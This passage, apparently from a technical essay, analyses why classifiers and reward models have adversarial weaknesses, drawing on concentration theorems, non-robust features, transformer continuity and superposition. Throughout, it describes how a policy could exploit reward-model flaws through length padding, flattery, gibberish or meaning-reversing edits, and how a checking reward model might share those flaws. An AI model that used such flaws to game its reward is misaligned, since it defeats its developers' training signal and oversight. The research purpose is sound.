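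Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the vulnerability comes from geometry, from the data and from the networks. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is valid, but real images appear to violate its main premise by an enormous margin, so it cannot fully explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Much of the weakness must have other causes, such as how networks store features and how people train them.

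## What the concentration theorems say about text

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can change a token only by replacing it with another. The simplest measure of such a change is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Concentration theorems exist for this distance too. They require the tokens to be statistically independent, but unlike the image theorem, they don't require the inputs to be spread evenly over all possible inputs.

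### A bound for independent tokens

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, and each comes from its own fixed distribution regardless of the others. Take any set $S$ of texts, such as those a scorer gets wrong, and let $S_b$ contain every text within $b$ replacements of a member of $S$. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand:

$$P(S_b) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{P(S)}.$$

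If the scorer is wrong on 1% of texts, then 99% of texts are within $b$ replacements of an error once $e^{-b^2/n}$ is at most 0.01 × 0.01. This holds when $b$ is at least $\sqrt{n \ln 10{,}000}$, or about $3.03\sqrt{n}$. The table gives the number of replacements that is always enough for 99% of texts.

| Length in tokens | Scorer wrong on 1% of texts | Scorer wrong on 1 text in a billion |
|---|---|---|
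| 20 | 14 (70%) | no guarantee |
| 400 | 61 (15%) | 101 (25%) |
| 10,000 | 304 (3%) | 504 (5%) |

The number of replacements grows with the square root of the text's length, so the share of the text replaced shrinks as the text gets longer. As on the sphere, better accuracy gives little more protection.

McDiarmid's inequality, also a standard result, gives the same figures. Let $d$ be the number of token replacements a random text needs to reach $S$. Replacing one token changes $d$ by at most 1, so the inequality says that $d$ is $t$ or more below its average with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/n}$. The same bound applies to being $t$ or more above the average. Texts in $S$ have $d = 0$. If they make up 1% of 400-token texts, the average of $d$ can be at most about 30, because with a higher average fewer than 1% of texts would have $d = 0$. At most 1% of texts exceed the average by another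 30 or so, which gives the total of 61.

The bound is close to the best possible. Suppose each of a text's 400 tokens is equally likely to be formal or informal, and a classifier errs on texts with at least 223 formal tokens, which are about 1.2% of all texts. About 99% of texts have at least 177 formal tokens, so replacing at most 46 informal tokens with formal ones is enough to make the classifier err on them.

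### How an attacker could find the errors

An attacker can exploit a nearby error only by finding it. In the example above, a typical text has 200 formal tokens and needs 23 more. If the attacker replaces 23 randomly chosen tokens with random ones, the chance that every replacement helps is less than 1 in 100 trillion.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, give an algorithm that does find such errors. It works through the text from left to right. At each position, it uses random endings to estimate the chance that the finished text will be in $S$, and then applies three rules:

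1. If some replacement for the current token would multiply this chance by at least $e^\lambda$, make the best replacement.
2. Otherwise, if the current token would divide the chance by at least $e^\lambda$, make the best replacement.
3. Otherwise, keep the token.

These rules never let the chance fall to zero. After the last token the chance must be either 0 or 1, so it is 1 and the text is in $S$. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and exact knowledge of the chances, the algorithm makes at most $\sqrt{2n\ln(1/P(S))}$ replacements on average, which is 61 for 400 tokens and a 1% error rate. With these values, it replaces a token whenever doing so would raise the chance by at least 16%, and 99% of texts need no more than 121 replacements.

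The version with estimated chances runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, $1/P(S)$ and $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure rate. The number of replacements stays within a constant factor of the best possible. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm, from *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018), has a guarantee that allows an average of more than 9,000 replacements in this case. At a 1% error rate, that guarantee is meaningful only for texts longer than about 212,000 tokens.

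Etesami and colleagues also show why the algorithm has to look so far ahead. For some sets $S$, no efficient method succeeds if it chooses all its test texts in advance or tests only texts close to the original.

At least for independent tokens, these results rule out the possibility that errors are close but too hard to compute, which defenders might have hoped for. They don't give a practical way to attack a reward model, because telling a 1% chance of an error from a 1.16% chance takes tens of thousands of random endings for each replacement considered. The attacker must also know whether each finished text is an error, which requires its true value as well as its score, so someone would have to judge all those texts.

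### Whether real text meets the premises

Independent tokens produce word salad. In the gibberish study, an experiment close to this setting, random tokens outscored GPT-5's answer about 1% of the time on the Qwen-based reward model. If that rate holds for a single prompt and strings of 400 independent tokens, then 99% of such strings are within 61 token replacements of one that outscores GPT-5's answer. On the Llama-based model, no random string in the test outscored GPT-5's answer, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

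The tokens in real text depend on one another, so the bound can fail completely. Suppose 99% of texts are in English and 1% in French, and a scorer is wrong about exactly the French ones. Its error rate is 1%, but turning a 400-token English text into a French one takes nearly 400 replacements instead of the 61 given by the bound.

Even mild dependence weakens the guarantee. The theorem's independent units can be whole sentences, so it applies to a text of 20 sentences in which words depend on one another only within a sentence. The first row of the table covers this case, and the attacker may have to rewrite 14 of the 20 sentences. Sentences in a real answer also depend on one another, so even 14 is an optimistic figure for the attacker.

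Etesami and colleagues extend their result to dependent tokens, but the extended theorem limits only how often the attacker must intervene, and the final text can be far from the original. Suppose a language model writes a text token by token, and an attacker can override some tokens as they appear. The model then continues from the altered text. The attacker can steer the text into $S$ with about the same number of overrides as before. In the bilingual example, making the first word French might be enough. This one override would also change nearly every later token.

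Hamming distance is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. Changing "not safe" to "now safe" is one replacement, but it reverses the advice. Inserting a harmless word at the start of a text shifts every later token, which can change almost every position. A good paraphrase may have the same token as the original at only a few positions.

The theorem still holds, because under the error-region definition the scorer does get the nearby text wrong. But that text may mean something very different from the original. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly $10^{360}$ texts lie within 61 replacements of a given 400-token text, including answers that give different facts and recommend the opposite course of action. An error somewhere among them is much weaker evidence of fragility than an error on a paraphrase, the kind of error reWordBench tests for.

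A distance based on meaning would be more useful, but there is no agreed one, let alone one under which text is known to concentrate. The number of independent ways in which meanings can vary would matter a lot. If a text's meaning consisted of 100 independent features, the bound would allow 31 of them to change, which few people would call a small change. None of the three papers behind these theorems measures concentration in real text or in embeddings, the numerical representations that language models compute from text. The search for isolated error regions that researchers ran on images might also work on embeddings.

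A reward model gives a score instead of a label, but this is the easiest obstacle to remove because, as Mahloujifar and colleagues note, $S$ can be any undesirable event. For the top-score claim, $S$ can be the set of bad answers that score at least as high as the best good ones.

Nobody knows $P(S)$, and it may be extremely small. If it is one in a trillion, the bound for 400 tokens rises to 114 replacements. Below about $10^{-172}$, there is no guarantee. Individual strings can be this improbable, since any one sequence of 400 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a probability of about $10^{-1880}$. For the pessimistic scorer with at least one good checked answer, $S$ is empty. Concentration can therefore show that high-scoring bad answers are close to ordinary ones if they are common enough, but it can't show that they exist.

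### Why closeness matters less to an optimiser

As the first section explained, a policy in training doesn't have to stay close to any given text. If 1% of the starting model's answers belong to $S$, drawing 459 samples gives a 99% chance of finding at least one such answer, without editing any text.

This also makes the polynomial-time result less important for reward models. The algorithm's running time can grow with $1/P(S)$, which is roughly the number of random samples needed to find a member of $S$. When $S$ is common enough for the algorithm to be practical, an optimiser that can choose any text could find a member by sampling. The algorithm is useful mainly to someone who has to stay close to a given text.

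The drift penalty depends on how probable the policy's answers are under the starting model, not on how many tokens change. If a policy produces only members of $S$, in the same proportions as the starting model does, its KL divergence from that model is $\ln(1/P(S))$. This is 4.6 if $S$ has probability 1% and 20.7 if it has probability one in a billion, regardless of Hamming distance. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a one-in-a-billion family of bad answers is worth adopting if it scores more than about 2.1 points above everything else.

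The distance to an adversarial input still affects how much computation it takes to find one. A search that changes one token at a time needs at least as many changes as the Hamming distance. If it tries 256 candidates for each change, as one attack on retrained reward models did, then 61 changes take about 16,000 evaluations, provided that each change raises the score. If the scores don't rise along the way, the search can't use them to narrow down the $10^{360}$ possibilities. The concentration theorems guarantee that the distance is short, but not that the scores rise along the way.

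### Tokens that correlate with labels by chance

The theorems so far assume that a scorer makes errors. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reason why text models make exploitable ones. Many words carry no information about the correct label, but with a large vocabulary and limited data, some of them will appear more often in one class by chance, and a model may treat them as evidence for that class. Suppose "definitely" happens to be more common in positive reviews and "certainly" does not. Replacing "certainly" with "definitely" then makes a review look more positive to the model without changing its meaning.

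Their first proposition estimates how many such words there are. Suppose the vocabulary includes $V$ uninformative tokens, each with a probability of at most $p$ that is the same in both classes. The data contain $D$ words, half in each class. A token is spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the target class and the other class exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The expected number of spurious tokens is at least approximately

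$$V\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (The proposition gives this as the exact number, but the proof shows only that it is a lower bound.)

Suppose 10 million words of data contain 50,000 uninformative tokens, each making up one word in a million. Let $\gamma = \ln 2$, so that a token counts as spurious if it appears more than twice as often in the target class as in the other. The formula gives about 710 such tokens. This is too low, because the variance of the log ratio here is four times the $\sigma^2$ in the formula. The correct variance gives about 6,800, or one in seven. The share is this high because each token appears only about five times per class.

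For a fixed vocabulary, the number of spurious tokens falls quickly as the dataset grows. With 100 million words, the corrected formula gives only about 13. Large preference datasets should therefore contain few spurious common words, though rare ones will remain. Phrases are harder to cover, because 50,000 tokens form 2.5 billion possible pairs. A network that responds to particular phrases could still pick up chance correlations from a dataset large enough to avoid the problem for single words, but the proposition doesn't address this.

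Kuleshov and colleagues also assume that adding a spurious token raises the target class's score by at least $\gamma$. This is true by construction for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up evidence from word frequencies, but it is an assumption for neural networks. Where it holds, 29 spurious tokens from the example above are enough to outweigh 20 informative words that each shift the log odds by 1.

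If we treat preferred and rejected answers as the two classes, the argument also applies to reward models. A policy could then raise its score by adding words that were common in preferred answers only by chance.

Real classifiers are more fragile than concentration alone would require. Kuleshov and colleagues searched for word replacements that kept both the meaning of a text and its plausibility under a language model roughly constant. Replacing about 10% of the words on average reduced one neural network's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. People classified the altered texts about as well as the originals. The attack succeeded with a smaller share of changes than Talagrand's bound allows for a 400-token text, even though it had to keep meanings similar and the bound has no such restriction.

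The largest drop in accuracy, however, is evidence against chance as the main explanation. Kuleshov and colleagues trained a network to tell real protein-coding stretches of mouse DNA from copies with half their letters randomly changed. The attack replaced codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code, with others that code for the same building block of the protein. This left the protein unchanged, but accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%.

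DNA has only 64 codons, and the network trained on 100,000 sequences, so chance could hardly make one codon seem twice as common in one class. More likely, real genes use some codons more often than their synonyms, and the network learned this pattern. Kuleshov and colleagues mention real correlations as another source of adversarial examples, one that more data would not remove. Training on small adversarial changes to the network's internal representation of the input helped, but accuracy under attack was still only 33.9%.

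### When a word reverses the meaning but not the score

A reward model can also fail by reacting too little. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if two texts have the same length and final token, and differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their positions, the model's outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This $\delta$ depends on the model and on $\varepsilon$, but not on the length of the text. Given any amount chosen in advance, replacing one token other than the last therefore changes the output by less than that amount if the text is long enough.

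The reason is that transformers work by averaging. In each attention layer, every position computes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. Under the theorem's assumptions, the weights before normalisation all lie between two positive limits, $c$ and $C$. One altered token among $n$ therefore has at most a share

$$\frac{C}{C + (n-1)c}$$

of the total weight at the final position, and this share shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The harder part of the proof concerns early positions, which average over only a few tokens. A change near the start can alter them a great deal. Pasten and colleagues show that the strongly affected positions remain a small share of the text from one layer to the next, so their effect on the final position also stays small.

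The theorem requires continuous operations, a fixed number of layers and bounded positional encodings, which are the numbers that represent each token's position. The widely used sinusoidal and rotary encodings are bounded, but some variants that sharpen attention as the text grows are not. The theorem also doesn't cover models that reason step by step if the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

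There is no numerical value for $\delta$, and in practice it could be tiny. Suppose the largest attention weight can be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the smallest. In a single layer, the formula above then guarantees that any one token has less than 1% of the weight only if the text is longer than about 2.2 million tokens. A token's actual share could be much smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee may apply only to texts far longer than ordinary answers.

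Pasten and colleagues study next-token predictions and don't discuss reward models, but their proof also shows that changes in the network's final internal vector are limited. A reward model would compute its score from this vector. Reward models commonly read it at a fixed end marker, which satisfies the condition on the final token. So it is reasonable to infer that a reward model of this type must miss some one-word reversals of meaning in sufficiently long answers.

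Suppose a very long medical answer warns about a drug only once, and changing "not" to "now" turns that warning into a recommendation. If the change lowers the score by at most 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives at most a 52% chance that a judge prefers the safe version, though any informed judge would prefer it. The error claim then follows from the architecture of this type of reward model, whatever the training data, as long as such answers exist at the required length.

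The inference also nearly establishes the top-score claim. If the best good answer is long enough and depends on one word in this way, a bad version of it scores almost as high, but the theorem doesn't imply that the bad version scores higher. A policy would therefore have almost no incentive to avoid the bad version, but no clear incentive to produce it either. A model that gives every long answer a low score would satisfy the theorem without giving any bad long answer a high score.

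Pasten and colleagues tested language models on 100 Python functions, each longer than 100 tokens, with and without a syntax error created by changing one token. They asked the models whether each version would compile. Llama 3 8B gave different answers to the two versions in only 21% of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 in none. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family detected the change more often than smaller ones. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini failed in at least 20% of cases. On a set of shorter functions, models trained to follow instructions still failed in more than 15% of cases.

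These failures show that models can miss a decisive token in short texts, but they are weak evidence that continuity is the cause. The larger Gemma models did better on functions of the same length, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked skill. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. More direct evidence comes from a test in which Pasten and colleagues replaced the usual attention formula with one that sharpens as the text grows. The models became markedly more sensitive to small changes in strings of zeros. Changes near the end of such strings mattered much more than changes near the start. If reward models behave similarly, a reversal early in a long answer would be the hardest to catch.

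Continuity also limits how often random strings can score highly. Let $m$ be the median score of random strings of independent tokens that all have the same end marker. At least half of the strings score $m$ or less. By Talagrand's bound, all but a fraction $2e^{-\delta^2 n}$ of the strings can be turned into one of these by replacing at most $\delta n$ tokens, so by continuity they score at most $m + \varepsilon$. If $\delta$ were 5%, at most 1.3% of strings of 2,000 tokens could score above $m + \varepsilon$, and at most 3 in 100 billion strings of 10,000 tokens. Nobody has measured $\delta$ for a reward model, but the combined bound is consistent with the low scores of random tokens in the gibberish study.

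## The experiment behind the non-robust features explanation

The concentration theorems leave much of the fragility of image classifiers unexplained. A popular alternative explanation attributes it to patterns in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label, though people can't see them and tiny changes can reverse them. On this view, a fragile classifier has learned something true about its data.

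### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the most damaging change in $\Delta(x)$, the set of changes open to the attacker:

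$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose two classes of picture differ in shape, which people notice, and in brightness, but too slightly for people to see. Each of a picture's 3,072 values is on average 0.005 above mid-grey in one class and 0.005 below it in the other, with independent random variation of about 0.1. A single value identifies the class only 52% of the time, but the sum of all the values does so 99.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.01 toward the other class's average, which is less than 3 of the usual 255 brightness steps, the sum's accuracy drops to 0.3% and its usefulness falls from 0.94 to −0.94.

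Ordinary training doesn't favour shape over brightness, because any useful feature lowers the average error. Adversarial training minimises the error after the worst permitted change, and relying on brightness increases that error.

### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features cause the fragility, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

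1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its last internal layer turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, from which it computes the label.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels until its list of numbers nearly matches $g(x)$.
3. Give the adjusted image the label of $x$.
4. Train a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, then test it on untouched photographs.

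Because the starting image is random, any feature the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The last two columns show robust accuracy (the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack) for two limits on the Euclidean distance.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Distance up to 0.25 | Distance up to 0.5 |
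|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered by robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered by ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller distance from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the fragility comes partly from the data. But training on the filtered images gave much less robustness than adversarial training did.

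Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a larger gap when each value could change by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 2.0% for a network trained on filtered images and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. To find out why, they used the first network as a filter. The images it produced looked much like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that this network was also using non-robust features. So the features a network uses depend on how it processes its data as well as on the data themselves.

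### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. The changes had a Euclidean size of at most 0.5, which is about 2 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

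With random target classes, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. On a selection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine classes, it reached 87.9%. In a stricter version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". Accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet selection.

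The stricter result is surprising because every training picture labelled "deer" shows a cat. A person who learned from these pictures would call cats deer. The network instead recognised many real deer, although it had never seen a picture of a deer with that label. It must have learned to do this from the tiny changes that made the first network classify the cats as deer. If those changes had exploited only an accidental flaw in the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real deer from them.

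The random version is weaker evidence because the changes may also strengthen faint traces of robust features, such as a deer's outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The stricter version guards against this because its robust features point to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network gave the answer a person trained on the same pictures would give, such as "deer" for a cat, for 16.2% of the photographs. When they built the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network, this figure rose to 65.5%, and accuracy on the correct labels fell to 5.8%.

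Shared non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the stricter data, and the types that learned most from it were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* and got similar results. They reached 59.2% accuracy on a set of pathology images where guessing gives 11%. They used only random targets, so faint robust traces may have contributed. The value of non-robust features also depended on the test images. Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using these features, lowered accuracy on the ordinary pathology images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions altered by blur,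 noise and similar distortions. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks even on some unaltered photographs.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that the result depends on how the attacker finds the adversarial examples. He trained ten more networks on the same task, then searched for changes that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten kept the right one. This discourages changes that alter features the networks share.

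Nakkiran's attack fooled the target network about 99% of the time. The table shows how often its adversarial examples also fooled a freshly trained network, and the results when he repeated the next-class experiment with them. "Person's answer" again means the answer a person would learn from the mislabelled pictures.

| Attack and limit | Also fools a fresh network | Retrained network gives correct answer | Retrained network gives person's answer |
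|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, each value by up to 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, each value by up to 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, distance up to 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, distance up to 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

So a network can have adversarial examples that carry almost no useful information about the target class. In the first row, the retrained network also followed the visible content of the pictures more often than the hidden changes. This qualifies the original finding, since it means networks don't always prefer non-robust features.

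Nakkiran also built a task that by any reasonable standard has no non-robust features. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can tell them apart even if each pixel is changed by almost half the range from black to white. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.5% of that range flipped its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Reward models could have the same weakness, since people often disagree about which answer is better and some preference labels are bound to be mistakes.

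In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original group accepted most of this. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is their only cause. They claimed that fixing the accidental flaws would not remove the vulnerability, because networks would still rely on non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's examples support the proposed link between useful features and transfer, since they neither come from useful features nor transfer between networks.

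Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is by checking whether a successful attack on one network also affected four others of the same design. With changes of up to 1/255 per value, about 64% of successful attacks barely affected the others. At 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%. Accidental flaws therefore seem to matter most when the attacker can make only very small changes, and a policy that can write any text is far less constrained.

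### Whether the features are useful for anything else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised a different objection, that a feature that helps a network predict labels might be a shortcut that works only for that kind of training. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of the images using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise the classes from each network's internal representation.

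On CIFAR-10, the non-robust images gave as little as 31% of the originals' accuracy, depending on the method, while the robust ones gave at least 79% with every method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the non-robust images gave 65% with ordinary training on labels but only 7% with the method that matches altered copies. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even networks of the same design.

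This shows that non-robust features carry less information about the content of an image than the word "useful" suggests. It doesn't refute the 2019 result, which concerns only the prediction of labels and is still relevant to reward models because they learn from preference labels. But it suggests that the flaw arises from the data and the training goal together. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on text without preference labels, which might offer some protection, but later training on preferences would still push the network toward shortcuts.

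### What would correspond in a reward model

Researchers have also applied the idea to text. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) attributes the weakness of text classifiers to non-robust features and reports large gains in robust accuracy from limiting how much information a model keeps. For reward models, the natural counterpart of a non-robust feature is a textual pattern that predicts preference in the data but that a writer can produce without writing a better answer.

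The definitions carry over with one change. Let $a$ be the preferred answer in a comparison and $b$ the rejected one. A pattern $f$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[f(a) - f(b)]$ is positive. It is non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(a) - \sup_{b'} f(b')\Big] < 0,$$

where $b'$ stands for any rewrite of $b$ that is no better than $b$. The rewrite can be as long and as different as the writer likes, so this version doesn't depend on small changes.

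Length is the best-documented candidate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of preference. A policy can exploit even a weak correlation. Suppose one answer in each pair is 100 words longer than the other, and people prefer the longer one 60% of the time. If the score rises linearly with length, the Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices by adding about 0.4 points per 100 words. A policy could then gain 12 points by padding a bad answer with 3,000 words, which could raise its score above those of the best answers. A real network's score might level off at lengths beyond those in the data, so the gain depends on how the network extrapolates.

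*UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for other surface patterns that predict which answer is better. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals almost always predicted the label. In another category, length and formatting predicted the rejected answer, and in a third, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the test. A reward model could exploit the patterns that were found, but the search didn't use one, so it doesn't show whether any model does.

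Trained reward models seem to rely on such patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as flattery, padding and vagueness, which had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes a similar problem in reward models that judge answers about images. In one dataset, the rejected answers were good answers with false details inserted. The models learned to associate certain descriptions with bad answers regardless of the question, and slight changes to the wording made them fail.

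Removing a pattern can reduce accuracy, as it did for images. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that made scores depend less on length. Both lowered overall accuracy on preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

The parallel with images is still incomplete. People can see length and flattery, so developers can measure them, whereas the non-robust features in photographs look like noise. Also, nobody seems to have run the relabelling experiment on a reward model. A researcher could take bad answers that a reward model scores highly, mark them as preferred to good ones, and train a new reward model on these pairs alone. If the new model ranked ordinary pairs correctly more than half the time, the bad answers would contain patterns that predict preference; otherwise, they would look more like Nakkiran's examples.

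The high-scoring gibberish described earlier could be of either kind. Its score stayed low until the last eighth of the text, which would be unexpected if each part simply added more of a useful pattern. The Adv-RM attack resembles Nakkiran's method more closely because it also looks for flaws that a second model doesn't share. The flaws it finds may therefore be mostly accidental.

Even where the explanation is right, it doesn't show that every learner must have adversarial inputs. It applies only when the data contain a pattern that predicts the label but isn't what people care about, and when training rewards any accurate prediction. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists and adversarial training finds it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that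 adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features, which also reduces superposition. For a reward model, the harder task is specifying the changes to train against, because they include every way of making an answer look better without improving it.

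## Explanations from how networks store features and how they are trained

The non-robust features explanation attributes much of classifiers' fragility to the data. Other explanations attribute it to how the network packs information into a limited number of dimensions, to the kinds of solutions gradient descent tends to find, or to a shortage of parameters. Each explanation implies a different remedy for reward models.

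### Superposition and the readout formula

A network turns each input into an internal vector $h$, a list of numbers. Researchers often model this vector as a sum of features, such as "is in French", each with its own direction $v_i$ of length 1 and its own strength $a_i$:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

A later layer can check for feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ points along $v_j$. The result is

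$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

which is the feature's own activation plus the activations of all the others, weighted by how much their directions overlap with $v_j$. This second part is called interference.

Interference disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such directions. The internal vectors of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and the model chooses its next token from more than 128,000. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. An ordinary input contains only a few features, so the interference is small and the network can remove it by subtracting a threshold.

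The smallest instructive case has five features in two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.309$. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, it reads as 1. If only one of its neighbours is present at that strength, A reads as 0.309, and a threshold of 0.4 removes the false reading.

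Suppose A is absent and both of its neighbours have strength 2. A then reads as $2 \times 0.309 + 2 \times 0.309 = 1.24$, which is more than it reads when it is actually present. The two neighbours read as only $2 - 2 \times 0.809 = 0.38$ each, so the threshold removes them. The internal vector is the same one A alone would produce at strength 1.24, so no later layer that receives only these two dimensions can detect the mistake.

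A typical reward model also computes its score along one direction, since its last layer multiplies the final internal vector by a fixed list of weights. The formula therefore suggests that a bad answer could score highly by combining many features that are unrelated to quality but overlap slightly with the reward direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. A hundred irrelevant features of strength 1 would usually shift the score by about 0.16, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. If a search used only features with positive overlap, a hundred of them would raise the score by about 1.25.

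This is an inference from the geometry, not a measurement on a reward model. It assumes the reward direction is random, but training reduces any overlap that causes errors on the training data. It also assumes that some text activates the chosen features together. Many networks rescale the internal vector to a roughly fixed length before the last layer, which limits how large the sum of the contributions can get.

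### Tests of the superposition account

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks exploit these overlaps by building a task in which they knew every feature's direction. Each input lists pieces of evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A small linear network compresses the input to $m < k$ dimensions before choosing a class. The researchers could recompute the correct class after every attack, so they counted only real mistakes.

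The most efficient way to push such a network from class $j$ to class $t$ is to change each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and $w_t - w_j$, the difference between the two class directions. A standard attack that follows the network's gradient produced nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual attacks was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means identical directions. Random directions gave about 0.

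The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradient of a linear network is built from the same overlaps. Removing the superposition was a more demanding test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attempts at each attack size succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew.

Stevinson and colleagues also used superposition to explain why an attack on one network often works on another. They varied how strongly the pieces of evidence were correlated in the training data. With no correlation, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. A stronger pattern that linked all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.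 Defences like Adv-RM use a second reward model to detect the first one's mistakes. If both models learned similar arrangements from similar data, they might make the same mistakes, which the defence would then miss.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, image models with a design similar to that of language models, and narrowed the layer before the final classification. When an attack made a network classify a truck as a car, it also raised or lowered the scores of unrelated classes. With 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well (a correlation of 0.89), but the network's ordinary accuracy was only 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, the accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on that network, so these overlaps explain little about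 how they worked, though overlaps in earlier layers may have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

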